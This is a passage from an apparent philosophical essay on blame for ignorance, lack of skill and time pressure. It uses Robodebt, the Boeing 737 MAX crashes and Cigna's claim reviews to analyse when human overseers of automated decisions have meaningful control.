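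Rudy admits he has no decisive argument against his opponents' idea of control, and he writes for readers who find his opponents' conclusion unacceptable. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people blame Alessandra largely because of what happened to the dog, which would be closely related to hindsight bias. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments published in 2019 by Samuel Murray and colleagues suggest that people mainly consider whether the forgetful person had an adequate opportunity to remember. The tracking claim fits the capacity views best, since prospective information includes what an agent could reasonably have found out.

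Talbert and Elizabeth Harman hold a quality-of-will view, on which blame is a response to someone's lack of concern for other people. A slaveholder who beats a slave shows this lack of concern even if she sincerely believes that slavery is permissible. Moral ignorance is therefore no excuse, even when the person is not to blame for being ignorant. Harman and Talbert require the agent to know what she is doing and what will probably follow, so they would not blame an officer who cared about getting refusals right and believed this one was correct. Angela Smith is stricter and thinks that even forgetting a friend's birthday can reveal too little concern. For her, it would matter whether the officer missed the error because she was rushed or because she did not care about claimants. On either version, a manager who knows that the system wrongly refuses people and sincerely thinks their hardship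 is unimportant is to blame.

A drawback of quality-of-will views is that they conflict with the tracking claim. Talbert accepts that people can be to blame even if nobody could reasonably have expected them to see that they were acting wrongly. William FitzPatrick takes a position in between. He blames people for ignorance that comes from vices such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity, provided that it was reasonable to expect them to do better. His example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who considers his methods permissibly aggressive. Levy replies that Potter does not see his arrogance as a vice and so, from his own point of view, has no reason to correct it. But then how much other people may expect of Potter depends on his opinion of himself.

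### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but people still blame him because he chose to get drunk. Philosophers call basing blame on an earlier choice "tracing". Manuel Vargas argues that tracing justifies blame less often than they assume, because the agent must have made the earlier choice freely and the later harm must have been reasonably foreseeable at that time.

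Timpe discusses two of Vargas's cases. Jeff decides at 15 to become a jerk because he thinks it will attract girls. He becomes one, and as a middle-aged manager he lays off employees cruelly without noticing that he is cruel. He seems to be to blame, but at 15 he could not have foreseen those layoffs. Paulina takes her two-year-old son to a park in Florida. An alligator appears, and she freezes with fear and surprise while it seizes him. She had known for years that she was afraid of such animals and could have had therapy, but she last considered it before she planned to have children.

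John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini answer that Vargas describes the harm too specifically. Jeff could not foresee that he would fire these employees on this day, but he could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. For Paulina, they choose a different benighting act, her failure to learn about Florida's wildlife before the trip. This fits Vargas's own description, in which she would have moved if the alligator had not surprised her.

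Timpe supports them with a general condition. The agent need only have believed, not necessarily consciously, that the earlier act might lead to the later one. A serious result need not be as likely as a minor one for the agent to be responsible, much as in Learned Hand's formula. Of two equally skilled jugglers in a crowded station, the one juggling glass vials of mustard gas has to pay more attention to a possible drop than the one juggling borrowed watches.

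An agent also meets Timpe's condition if she was culpably ignorant of the possible result. This makes the account circular if culpable ignorance must itself be explained by tracing. To avoid this circularity, Timpe tentatively suggests that someone is culpably ignorant only if most people in similar circumstances would have known. This test would be too lenient on agencies that buy automated systems, because if most agencies never measured their systems' error rates, none could be culpably ignorant of those rates.

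Tracing matters for the officer because approving thousands of drafts can become a habit. In her first week, she could have foreseen that she would miss errors if she stopped reading the files, so her early shortcuts could make her blameworthy now if she took them freely. But a quota of one file a minute left her little freedom, and the blame traces back to the manager who set it. For the agency, a wrongful refusal is serious, more like a dropped vial than a dropped watch, so even a slight suspicion of a fault is a reason to test.

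### Choosing not to know

Some people suspect the truth and avoid finding it out. Thomas Aquinas called this affected ignorance, and Timpe quotes his example of a man who wishes not to know so that he has an excuse for sin. Aquinas distinguished it from the ignorance of people who do not bother to learn what they should. An agency that never thinks of testing its system is negligent, whereas one that cancels a test because it fears the result is wilfully ignorant. The regress argument is a weaker defence for the wilfully ignorant, because they choose their ignorance. It may still be a defence for an official who has convinced himself that testing would be premature.

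American courts often treat wilful ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. In *United States v Jewell* (1976), a man had driven a car from Mexico with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He said that he knew about the compartment but not about the drugs. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because it considered deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge equally culpable. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that wilful ignorance requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. As with foreseeability, the result depends on whether the fact is that one particular refusal was wrong or that at least one of a month's refusals was wrong.

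The idea that wilful ignorance is as bad as knowledge is most plausible for people who would have acted the same way had they known. Timpe denies that ignorance excuses them and adapts a case from Aquinas. A man who plans to murder his enemy shoots at what he takes to be a deer and accidentally kills the enemy. Timpe holds him responsible for the killing, but this seems wrong. His plan makes him wicked, but it doesn't make this shot a murder. Similarly, an official who would have ignored a bad test result has a bad character, but he still had only a suspicion, not knowledge.

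Rudy agrees with Smith that doing wrong knowingly is always worse than doing it in ignorance. This is convincing when everything else is equal, because someone who only suspects a harm still thinks there may be none. But often other things differ. An agency that knows its error rate can correct its mistakes, or at least defend its decision to tolerate them. An agency that suspects a much higher rate and forbids testing prevents anyone from correcting its mistakes, now or later. The second agency seems to act worse, although it knows less.

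Buyers who cannot inspect a system may have no way to learn how it works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alexander Guerrero's view that people who eat meat are blameworthy if they know that they do not know whether the animal has significant moral status. He thinks that such people should hold back, even if they are not to blame for being uncertain. By the same reasoning, an agency that knows it cannot tell why its system refuses people should not let the system refuse them.

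This is too strict as a general rule. Doctors use anaesthetics that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown how patients respond to them. The agency could similarly test the system on old files for which it already knows the right answer, without seeing the code. It is at fault if it buys the system without testing it this way, or signs a contract that forbids such testing.

### Robodebt

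From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used the Robodebt scheme to recover benefits from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings. Recipients reported their income for each fortnight, but the department had only annual tax data. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the automated process spread the annual income evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported.

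Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits while she was out of work in the second half. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights for which she truthfully reported no income. The department demanded money back from people like her unless they could show that this was wrong.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme's averaging method did not comply with social security law and often gave wrong results. Officials knew of the legal objection before the scheme began. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, Human Services set out the plan in June 2014 without identifying legislation as an obstacle. A second department, Social Services, learned of it in October and sought its own legal advice. The lawyers replied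 in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation".

Social Services did not give Human Services this advice, as Holmes remarked at a hearing reported by SBS. Human Services knew of the objection anyway. In February 2015, it sent a minute to the responsible minister, Scott Morrison. On Holmes's reading, the minute recognised that averaging required a change in the law and was likely to misstate people's fortnightly income. In March, a cabinet committee approved the proposal, which mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle.

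Social Services could have sought advice from the Australian Government Solicitor in 2014. One witness, Mr Brown, thought this unnecessary because the internal advice was decisive enough to have ended the proposal. Human Services consulted lawyers three times in 2015 but, SBS reports, never explicitly asked them whether averaging was lawful. After public criticism, Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017, and officials discussed getting outside advice on averaging but decided against it. The department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, testified that officials were already struggling to manage other inquiries, according to Public Spectrum's *Robodebt scheme not reviewed due to ‘stretched resources’*.

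Social Services obtained new advice in 2017 that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* notes that the new advice cited no legislation or case law and was inconsistent with the advice of 2014. The department sent the Ombudsman both pieces of advice with an explanation that Holmes later found to be false. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law.

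When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court, the government again received advice that averaging was unlawful. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that one official said he took the advice to apply only to her case. The scheme continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation.

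All the accounts of culpable ignorance allow blame for officials who knew of the objection and hid it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct but referred neither to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

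The accounts differ over officials who did not know, or did not ask. On the regress argument, an official who sincerely believed that averaging was an established and lawful practice is blameless, unless she had earlier avoided the question while believing that she ought to ask it. On a capacity view, she is to blame if she had the authority and time to ask. Mulgan (2024) gives a verdict of this kind in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, placing major responsibility on the heads of legal divisions who did not pass on their staff's doubts and on senior leaders who did not press for independent advice. The Goulburn Post reports that Holmes likewise thought Christian Porter, a later minister, should "at least have directed his department" to produce any legal advice it had.

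Musolino's evidence about other inquiries resembles the exhausted surgeon's excuse. It might explain a delay of some weeks in early 2017, but the scheme ran for more than two years after that. Frontline staff who had never seen the 2014 advice have a much better excuse.

A quality-of-will theorist can judge officials without knowing what they believed about the law. Anyone who had read the February 2015 minute had been warned that averaging was likely to get people's incomes wrong, and carrying on despite that warning could show too little concern for those people. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality".

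Holmes also suspected wilful ignorance. She asked whether Morrison had "dishonestly refrained from making an obvious inquiry", and she found that Musolino had dishonestly held back advice in 2017 because she expected executives not to want it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that neither they nor two other senior officials, Kathryn Campbell and Catherine Halbert, had engaged in corrupt conduct. The Commission's conclusions apply a statutory definition of corruption, so they don't settle whether any of the four should have asked more questions.

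The Royal Commission recommended that if a department decides not to have draft legal advice finalised, it should record the decision and its reasons within three months. An official who signs such a record cannot later claim that she never considered the matter. Even Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy would then have a conscious decision to examine.

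## The competence and time to decide well

Rudy excuses the exhausted surgeon because she lacked a fair opportunity to notice her mistake. The idea that blame depends on ability and opportunity is best known from Hart, who used it to explain how people can deserve punishment for harm they never thought about.

### Capacity and fair opportunity

Some lawyers thought that only intention or foresight could justify punishment, so punishing negligence was no better than strict liability. Hart replied, in a passage Greenberg quotes in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, that what matters is whether offenders had "the normal capacities, physical and mental" for obeying the law and a fair opportunity to use them. The mental capacities include thinking before acting, remembering what one has to do, and telling a dangerous situation from a harmless one. Someone who carelessly breaks a vase usually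 has all of these, so he could have thought about what he was doing. Hart would say that a person "could not have helped it" if, for example, his memory was defective or repeated instruction had never had any effect on him.

Hart wanted courts to ask whether the accused failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and then whether this accused, with his own capacities, could have taken them. Hart thought that a court imposes a form of strict liability if it convicts without asking the second question. According to Nayfeld, in *Criminal responsibility*, Hart based his rule on liberty and justice, not utility. People who can obey the law can also predict when it will punish them, so they can plan their lives around it.

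The rule depends heavily on what "could" means. Greenberg points out that we have to decide which facts about the person to hold fixed, such as her age and experience, or her being tired or distracted. If we hold fixed everything about the benefits officer at that moment, even that her eyes skipped a line, she could never have done better, but if we hold fixed only her general intelligence, she almost always could have. It seems fairest to hold fixed whatever she could not have changed in time, which includes her training, her quota and the length of her shift, but not how much she cared about getting it right.

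### Secure competence

In Joseph Raz's account, people are responsible for conduct that results from their powers to respond to reasons, whether these powers work or malfunction. This avoids the question of what a person could have done. Raz makes exceptions for powers that are blocked or suspended, as in sleep or amnesia, and for conduct outside the person's "domain of secure competence", which covers the things a person has mastered and can do easily.

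Raz's example is a driver who forgets to check his brakes and runs into the car in front. He may have fully intended to check them, so his will was not at fault. He is still responsible, because remembering such things is well within his normal abilities. He would not be responsible if the onset of dementia had made remembering extraordinarily hard.

Raz also explains why anyone should want to be responsible for slips like this. People's sense of who they are depends partly on what they can reliably do. When the driver accepts that the lapse was his, he affirms that he has mastered this part of driving. If others told him it had nothing to do with him, they would be treating him as disabled in that respect. *Nobody's Perfect* (2019) similarly describes negligence as an unwitting failure to do what is within one's competency.

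The benefits officer is therefore responsible if she misses the absence of a medical report, which she normally notices, but not if she misreads an assessment that nobody taught her to read. Her domain of secure competence also depends on time. An officer who catches nearly every error when she has ten minutes may catch fewer than half when she has one. If so, she is not securely competent at the task in one minute, although her skills have not changed.

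Raz distinguishes responsibility from liability to blame, but he thinks people are to blame for what they are responsible for unless they have an excuse. Greenberg objects that neither Raz nor Hart explains why a failure speaks badly of the person. He takes this objection from the legal theorist Andrew Simester and supports it with *State v Williams* (1971), an American case. Two Native American parents did not take their small child to a doctor because they thought he only had a toothache and feared the authorities would take him away. The tooth became gangrenous and he died. The parents had recognised illness and sought treatment on earlier occasions, so they had the capacity to see the danger. A court convicted them of manslaughter, but Greenberg doubts that they were to blame at all, and he has the same doubt about Alessandra, who forgot her dog in the hot van.

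Marcia Baron, defending Hart, replies that people who do wrong are culpable unless they have an excuse, and that neglecting an elementary precaution one could have taken is bad enough. Greenberg would require both capacity and some sign of ill will or insufficient good will. His requirement is persuasive for criminal punishment. An officer who conscientiously checks thousands of reports but misses one should acknowledge and correct the mistake, but it would be harsh to resent her for it.

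### The standard of the reasonable person

In civil cases, courts usually ask what a reasonable person would have done, not whether the defendant was able to do it. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's land. Over five weeks he was warned several times that it could catch fire, but said he "would chance it". The haystack caught fire and two of the neighbour's cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that if he had honestly used his best judgement, he should not be liable for his lack of intelligence. The court held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence. Chief Justice Tindal said that individual judgement was as variable as the length of people's feet and could not provide a rule. However, the case is a poor test of the principle, because the man had been warned repeatedly and did not need more intelligence to prevent the fire.

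*Nettleship v Weston* (1971) is a better test of whether responsibility should follow competence. Mrs Weston, a learner driver, panicked on a bend while a friend was teaching her, and the car hit a lamp post, fracturing his knee. Although she was doing her best, the English Court of Appeal held her to the same standard as a qualified driver.

Professionals have to meet the standard of their profession. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. The judge told the jury that a doctor must show the skill of an ordinary competent practitioner, and is not negligent if he follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of doctors, even if others disagree with it. The jury found for the hospital. The rule protects doctors who are competent but not outstanding.

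Beginners have to meet the standard of the post they fill. In *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017), a Court of Appeal case, a 25-year-old junior doctor saw a 13-month-old girl in an emergency department at about 5:20 in the morning. The girl's parents had sought help because her eyes had been rolling, which frightened them, but the doctor did not receive the ambulance notes and never found out why they had come at that hour. She diagnosed a common infection and sent the child home. The girl had a severe bacterial infection, which led to meningitis and left her deaf and brain-damaged.

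The trial judge found that a more experienced doctor would probably have asked the question that revealed the eye rolling, but that this was too much to expect of a junior. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Taking a patient's history is a basic skill, and the doctor had to meet the standard of a reasonably competent doctor in her post, whatever her age and experience. The court left in place the trial judge's finding that she was not negligent in missing subtle signs when she examined the child, because seeing them took more experience. This distinction resembles Raz's, except that the court considered what doctors in her post can normally do, while Raz would consider what she herself could normally do.

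Lord Justice Jackson admitted in the same case that it is harsh to hold people liable for what they could not help. He called the law a compromise and said, on the injured person's side, that people are entitled to expect certain general standards from those they encounter. Emergency patients do not choose their doctors, nor benefits claimants their officers, and they lose as much through incompetence as through carelessness.

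Problems of proof are another argument for the objective standard. From 1986, Australian courts held learner drivers to a lower standard of care towards the passenger supervising them, until the High Court ended this in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008). In that case, a 16-year-old with little experience and no permit swerved to avoid a piece of tyre on a gravel road and rolled a four-wheel-drive vehicle, leaving his supervising passenger tetraplegic. Four judges in the lower courts tried to apply the standard of a careful but inexperienced driver, which required them to separate the effects of inexperience from those of carelessness, and they reached four different results. Chief Justice Gleeson added that driving depends on alertness, health, sobriety and temperament as well as skill, and that some of these can change within a short time.

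Insurance makes the objective standard easier to bear. Gleeson thought the law would be intolerably harsh on motorists without insurance, although he did not accept it as a reason for the standard. If an insurer or employer pays, a finding of negligence is mainly a decision about who should bear the loss. Greenberg accepts that a civil defendant can be negligent without this reflecting badly on him.

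A criminal conviction is different, because no insurer can take it over. In *Elliott v C* (1983), a 14-year-old girl with learning difficulties, who had been out all night without sleep, poured white spirit on the floor of a garden shed and lit it. The magistrates acquitted her because the risk would not have been obvious to her even if she had thought about it. A higher court held that this was irrelevant, since the risk would have been obvious to a reasonably prudent person. Asking Hart's question about individual capacity would prevent this result. The House of Lords abandoned the rule behind the decision in *R v G*.

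Even civil courts make some allowance for personal limits. They judge children by the standard of children of the same age, and they take blindness into account. Oliver Wendell Holmes explained such exceptions by saying that everyone can recognise the defect and see that it makes certain precautions impossible. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), the Court of Appeal went further and cleared a lorry driver who crashed into a shop because his blood sugar was low from a condition he did not know he had. Courts seem to consider personal limits mainly when these are easy to verify and hard to fake. Concern about proof and faking is a good practical reason for the objective standard in compensation claims. But it does not show that people deserve blame for failing to do what they could not do, and the tracking claim remains sound as a claim about blame.

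### Taking on a task beyond one's skill

An unskilled person may be at fault for starting a task even if he then does his best. The second-century Roman jurist Gaius, in a passage preserved in Justinian's *Digest*, applies this rule to a mule driver who lacks the skill or strength to hold back his animals. The driver is at fault because nobody should take on a task when he knows, or ought to know, that his weakness will endanger others. Gleeson makes a similar point in the modern case of *Imbree*, noting that undertaking an activity without the skill to do it safely may itself be negligent.

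The rule reduces the conflict between Hart and the objective standard. The mule driver could not have held the animals, but he could have declined to drive them. The rule is a form of tracing, so it has the same limits. The person must have been free to refuse and must have had some reason to doubt his skill. People who know little about a task are often bad at judging how much they don't know.

Someone who takes on a task because her employer assigned it may meet neither condition. The leading English case is *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1987). In a special care unit for newborn babies, a junior doctor put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so the monitor misread the oxygen level in the baby's blood. He asked a more senior doctor to check his work, and the senior doctor missed the error. The majority of the Court of Appeal held the junior to the standard of his post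 but decided that he had met it by asking for help, and that the senior doctor was negligent. The third judge, Browne-Wilkinson, thought it unfair to apply that standard to a doctor who had properly taken the post in order to learn. He would have compared the junior with a careful doctor of the same experience, and left it open to patients to sue the health authority itself for providing staff without enough skill.

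By this reasoning, the benefits officer has done what she should if she tells her manager that she cannot read medical assessments. If he leaves her in the post, the fault is his. If she hides the problem to protect her job, she is partly at fault, though less than someone who volunteered for the work. If nobody told her which skills the work required, she may have had no reason to object. The Court of Appeal states that a hospital trust is liable if it puts a doctor in a position she lacks the skill for. This rule secures compensation for the patient, but the judgment still records that the junior doctor was negligent.

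### Deciding in a hurry

Even trained people need time to decide well. Williams (2020) describes people as finite agents who cannot foresee every risk or attend to everything at once. Courts are readier to allow for a lack of time than for a lack of skill. Under the emergency doctrine, they compare someone who faces sudden danger with a reasonable person in the same danger, not with one who has time to reflect. In *The Bywell Castle* (1879), a pleasure steamer had turned across the path of a cargo ship on the Thames, and the cargo ship's captain gave a wrong order moments before they collided. More than 600 people died. The Court of Appeal held that the cargo ship was not to blame, because the steamer had put it in extreme danger and nobody could expect perfect judgement at such a moment.

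The doctrine does not protect people from liability for creating the emergency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American case law, treats the need for a rapid decision as one factor in judging what was reasonable. It adds that someone who acts reasonably in the emergency may still be liable for causing it. A driver who speeds around a bend and finds a child in the road may brake as well as anyone could, but he is still at fault for speeding.

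It is less clear how the doctrine applies to people who are always in a hurry. One of the judges in *Wilsher* said courts should be slow to find negligence when an emergency forces a doctor to do too many things at once. But in *FB*, the Court of Appeal did not lower the standard for the doctor working through the night, although Lord Justice Jackson acknowledged the pressure on junior doctors.

A quota of one file a minute creates planned pressure that recurs every minute, so it is not a sudden emergency either. But the officer has as little time to think as people in emergencies do, and she did not cause the shortage. The manager caused it and had plenty of time to consider the quota. The emergency doctrine therefore supports excusing her but not him.

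### How long people need to take over

Researchers have studied time pressure most closely in automated driving, where a car may alert its driver to take back control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of about 1.5. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or another device, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had practised. Each of the 520 times is an average, so individual drivers vary more than these figures show.

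In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at motorway speed when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping normally requires a car to wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop by itself. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in most studies, but less than half of what Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver needed.

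Drivers also need time to drive well after they take back the wheel. *Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A law that held drivers responsible for everything that happened from the moment they touched the wheel would require more than most people can do.

The spread in time matters for document review too, although none of these experiments measured how long a review takes. If a file takes ten minutes on average and a tenth of the files take thirty, officers given ten minutes for each will rush the ones that take longest, where errors may be most likely. An agency should base the time allowed on the difficult files, or let officers put a file aside.

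### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The aircraft had an automated trim system, MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. Pilots could counter MCAS with a switch on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

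The Lion Air pilots could not have learned this from their manual. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. Boeing wanted to spare pilots of older 737s expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training became necessary. The Ethiopian crew had more information, because after the Lion Air crash Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of an existing procedure for uncontrolled trim, in which they switch off the electric trim motors.

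Boeing relied on certification guidance that assumed pilots would recognise and respond to such a failure within about four seconds. The committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) criticised Boeing for testing the assumption by activating MCAS in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause it to activate. The test pilots therefore did not face the other effects of a false reading, such as a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude were unreliable.

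The crews faced all of these at once. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to his first officer, who countered it less effectively. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim as Boeing had advised, but they were flying too fast to turn the manual trim wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down a final time.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said in April 2019 that in some cases the pilots had not completely followed the procedures. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT (2019), listed nine contributing factors in its final report on the Lion Air crash. They included the incorrect assumptions about pilots' responses, the missing information in the manuals, a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor, and the crew's difficulties with flying by hand, using checklists and communicating. The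 KNKT noted that similar weaknesses had appeared in the pilots' training. Ethiopia's final report on the later crash concentrated on MCAS. The American safety board agreed that MCAS had contributed but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had neglected the crew's performance, and argued that the pilots could have recovered the aircraft.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. Their success shows that it was possible to save the aircraft, but not that any reasonable crew would have done so. By Hart's standard, the Lion Air pilots did not have a fair opportunity. The case for criticising the Ethiopian crew is stronger because they at least knew of the procedure, although they had only about six minutes in the air. The weaknesses noted in training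 concern competence and raise the question of why the airline let these pilots fly. Boeing had years to examine its assumption, which its own test had contradicted.

In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Later that year, it accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died on Flight 302. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The Justice Department later accused Boeing of breaching the 2021 agreement. The department and Boeing made a new agreement in 2025, and a judge dismissed the charge that November.

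### Cigna's medical reviews

In the 737 MAX crashes, pilots lacked both information and time. The doctors who reviewed claims for Cigna, an American health insurer, had the training they needed and mainly lacked time. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that a system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for it. Cigna's doctors then signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

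Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting technology, not artificial intelligence, and helped pay doctors faster for common, relatively cheap tests. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. That timing made the decisions less urgent, but a patient may still have to pay the bill, and the lack of urgency makes it harder to justify spending so little time on each review.

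Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary and that the software had in effect made this decision. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to proceed, without ruling on whether the allegations were true.

If the allegations are true, no doctor could have found an error in 1.2 seconds, even without automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The lack of time would excuse a doctor for missing an error, but not for signing as though he had made a medical judgement, because he knew how long he had spent on the claim. The benefits officer is in the same position if her agency's letters tell claimants that an officer has carefully considered their case. She cannot give each file more than a minute, but she can tell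 her manager that the letters are untrue.

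## Practical control and a merely formal power to intervene

Someone has practical control over an outcome if she can change it in the time available. A formal power to intervene is only an entitlement, which may come from a rule, a job title or a button on a screen. A Cigna doctor could presumably have withheld his signature from any claim in a batch, but in 1.2 seconds he could not tell which claims to withhold it from. The tracking claim ties responsibility to practical control, so it needs an account of what such control requires.

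### Whether control requires alternatives

On the simplest account, someone controls an outcome if she could have acted differently and so prevented it. Porter and colleagues make the ability to choose otherwise a condition of moral responsibility. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt argued against such conditions with a thought experiment. Black wants Jones to do something and will force him, for example by manipulating his brain, if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

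Philosophers still disagree about whether the story works. David Widerker and Robert Kane asked how Black could know what Jones was about to decide. One answer is that Jones blushes beforehand if he is going to do what Black wants. If the blush guarantees the decision, something had already determined what Jones would do, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If the blush does not guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Frankfurt's defenders have since devised more elaborate cases that don't rely on such a sign.

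John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza accept Frankfurt's conclusion. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they distinguish regulative control, which includes the power to do otherwise, from guidance control, which does not. Their example is a learner driver in a car with dual controls. She steers right, and her instructor lets her, although he would have overruled her if she had steered left. She has guidance control because she steers the car to the right, but she lacks regulative control because she could not have made it go left.

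On their definition, someone has guidance control if she acts from a mechanism that is her own and moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit. It is moderately responsive if, when acting from it, she would recognise reasons in an understandable pattern and would act differently in at least one possible situation where she had sufficient reason to. It is her own if she has come to see herself as a fair target of praise and blame for what it produces.

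Requiring only one possible situation in which a person would act differently sets a low bar for control, as Alfred Mele pointed out. He imagined an agoraphobic man who has not left his house for years and would not leave it for his daughter's wedding next door, but would run out if the house were on fire. By this test, he seems to control his staying at home. Similarly, a benefits officer who approves refusals out of habit might stop only at something absurd, such as a claimant aged 300. That would show she was paying some attention, but it is poor evidence that she controls whether ordinary errors get through.

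When someone fails to prevent a harm, Fischer and Ravizza also consider whether her efforts would have made a difference. In one example, John sees a child drowning and walks on because he can't be bothered to help. He doesn't know that sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. Fischer and Ravizza hold John responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. Suppose the agency sends out every drafted refusal whichever button the officer presses, and hasn't told her. If she approves a wrong refusal without looking at it, she is responsible for not looking, but not for failing to stop the refusal.

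The tracking claim therefore does not depend on who is right about Jones. An agency asks an officer to review refusals so that she can stop some of the wrong ones, and she can do this only if her choice affects what happens. Someone who failed to prevent a harm had control over it only if they could have done something that would have prevented it.

### What an overseer needs

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven used guidance control to explain "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They set two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition (which is different from the tracking claim), a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand what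 it can do and accept that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

An airbag arguably meets both conditions, although nobody decides when to inflate it. The benefits system fails the tracking condition if it refuses people because it misreads their doctor's handwriting, since nobody at the agency considers bad handwriting a reason to refuse. It may also fail the tracing condition, because the developer knows the error rate but may not know that officers have only a minute per file, while the manager knows the time limit but not the error rate. Adding an officer to approve each refusal fixes neither failure unless she can find the errors.

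These conditions are better suited to judging a whole system than a particular person. Someone may understand the system perfectly and accept responsibility for it, yet have no way to stop today's refusals. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the individual overseer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

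- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the courses of action open to her and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do what her role requires.

In their view, meeting the first three conditions is enough to make an overseer morally responsible, and a responsible overseer who also meets the fourth is effective. An overseer of university admissions who deliberately marks down applicants of one race may meet the first three, and would then be fully responsible despite being ineffective.

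The condition of causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, which only seem to let the overseer intervene. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace where people routinely disregard what the overseer does. An unattractive option can still be real, so someone who can halt a production line has causal power even if halting it would be expensive.

The benefits officer has causal power over each refusal if her "reject" button works and nobody reverses her rejections. Time pressure can remove this power. Sterz and colleagues mention an override option that is available for only a split second. The officer has a full minute, so she always has time to press the button.

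She mostly lacks epistemic access. She does not know the system's error rate, she cannot read medical assessments, and a minute is too short to find a mistake deep in a file. Sterz and colleagues do not list competence separately, because they think competence matters by helping people meet the other conditions.

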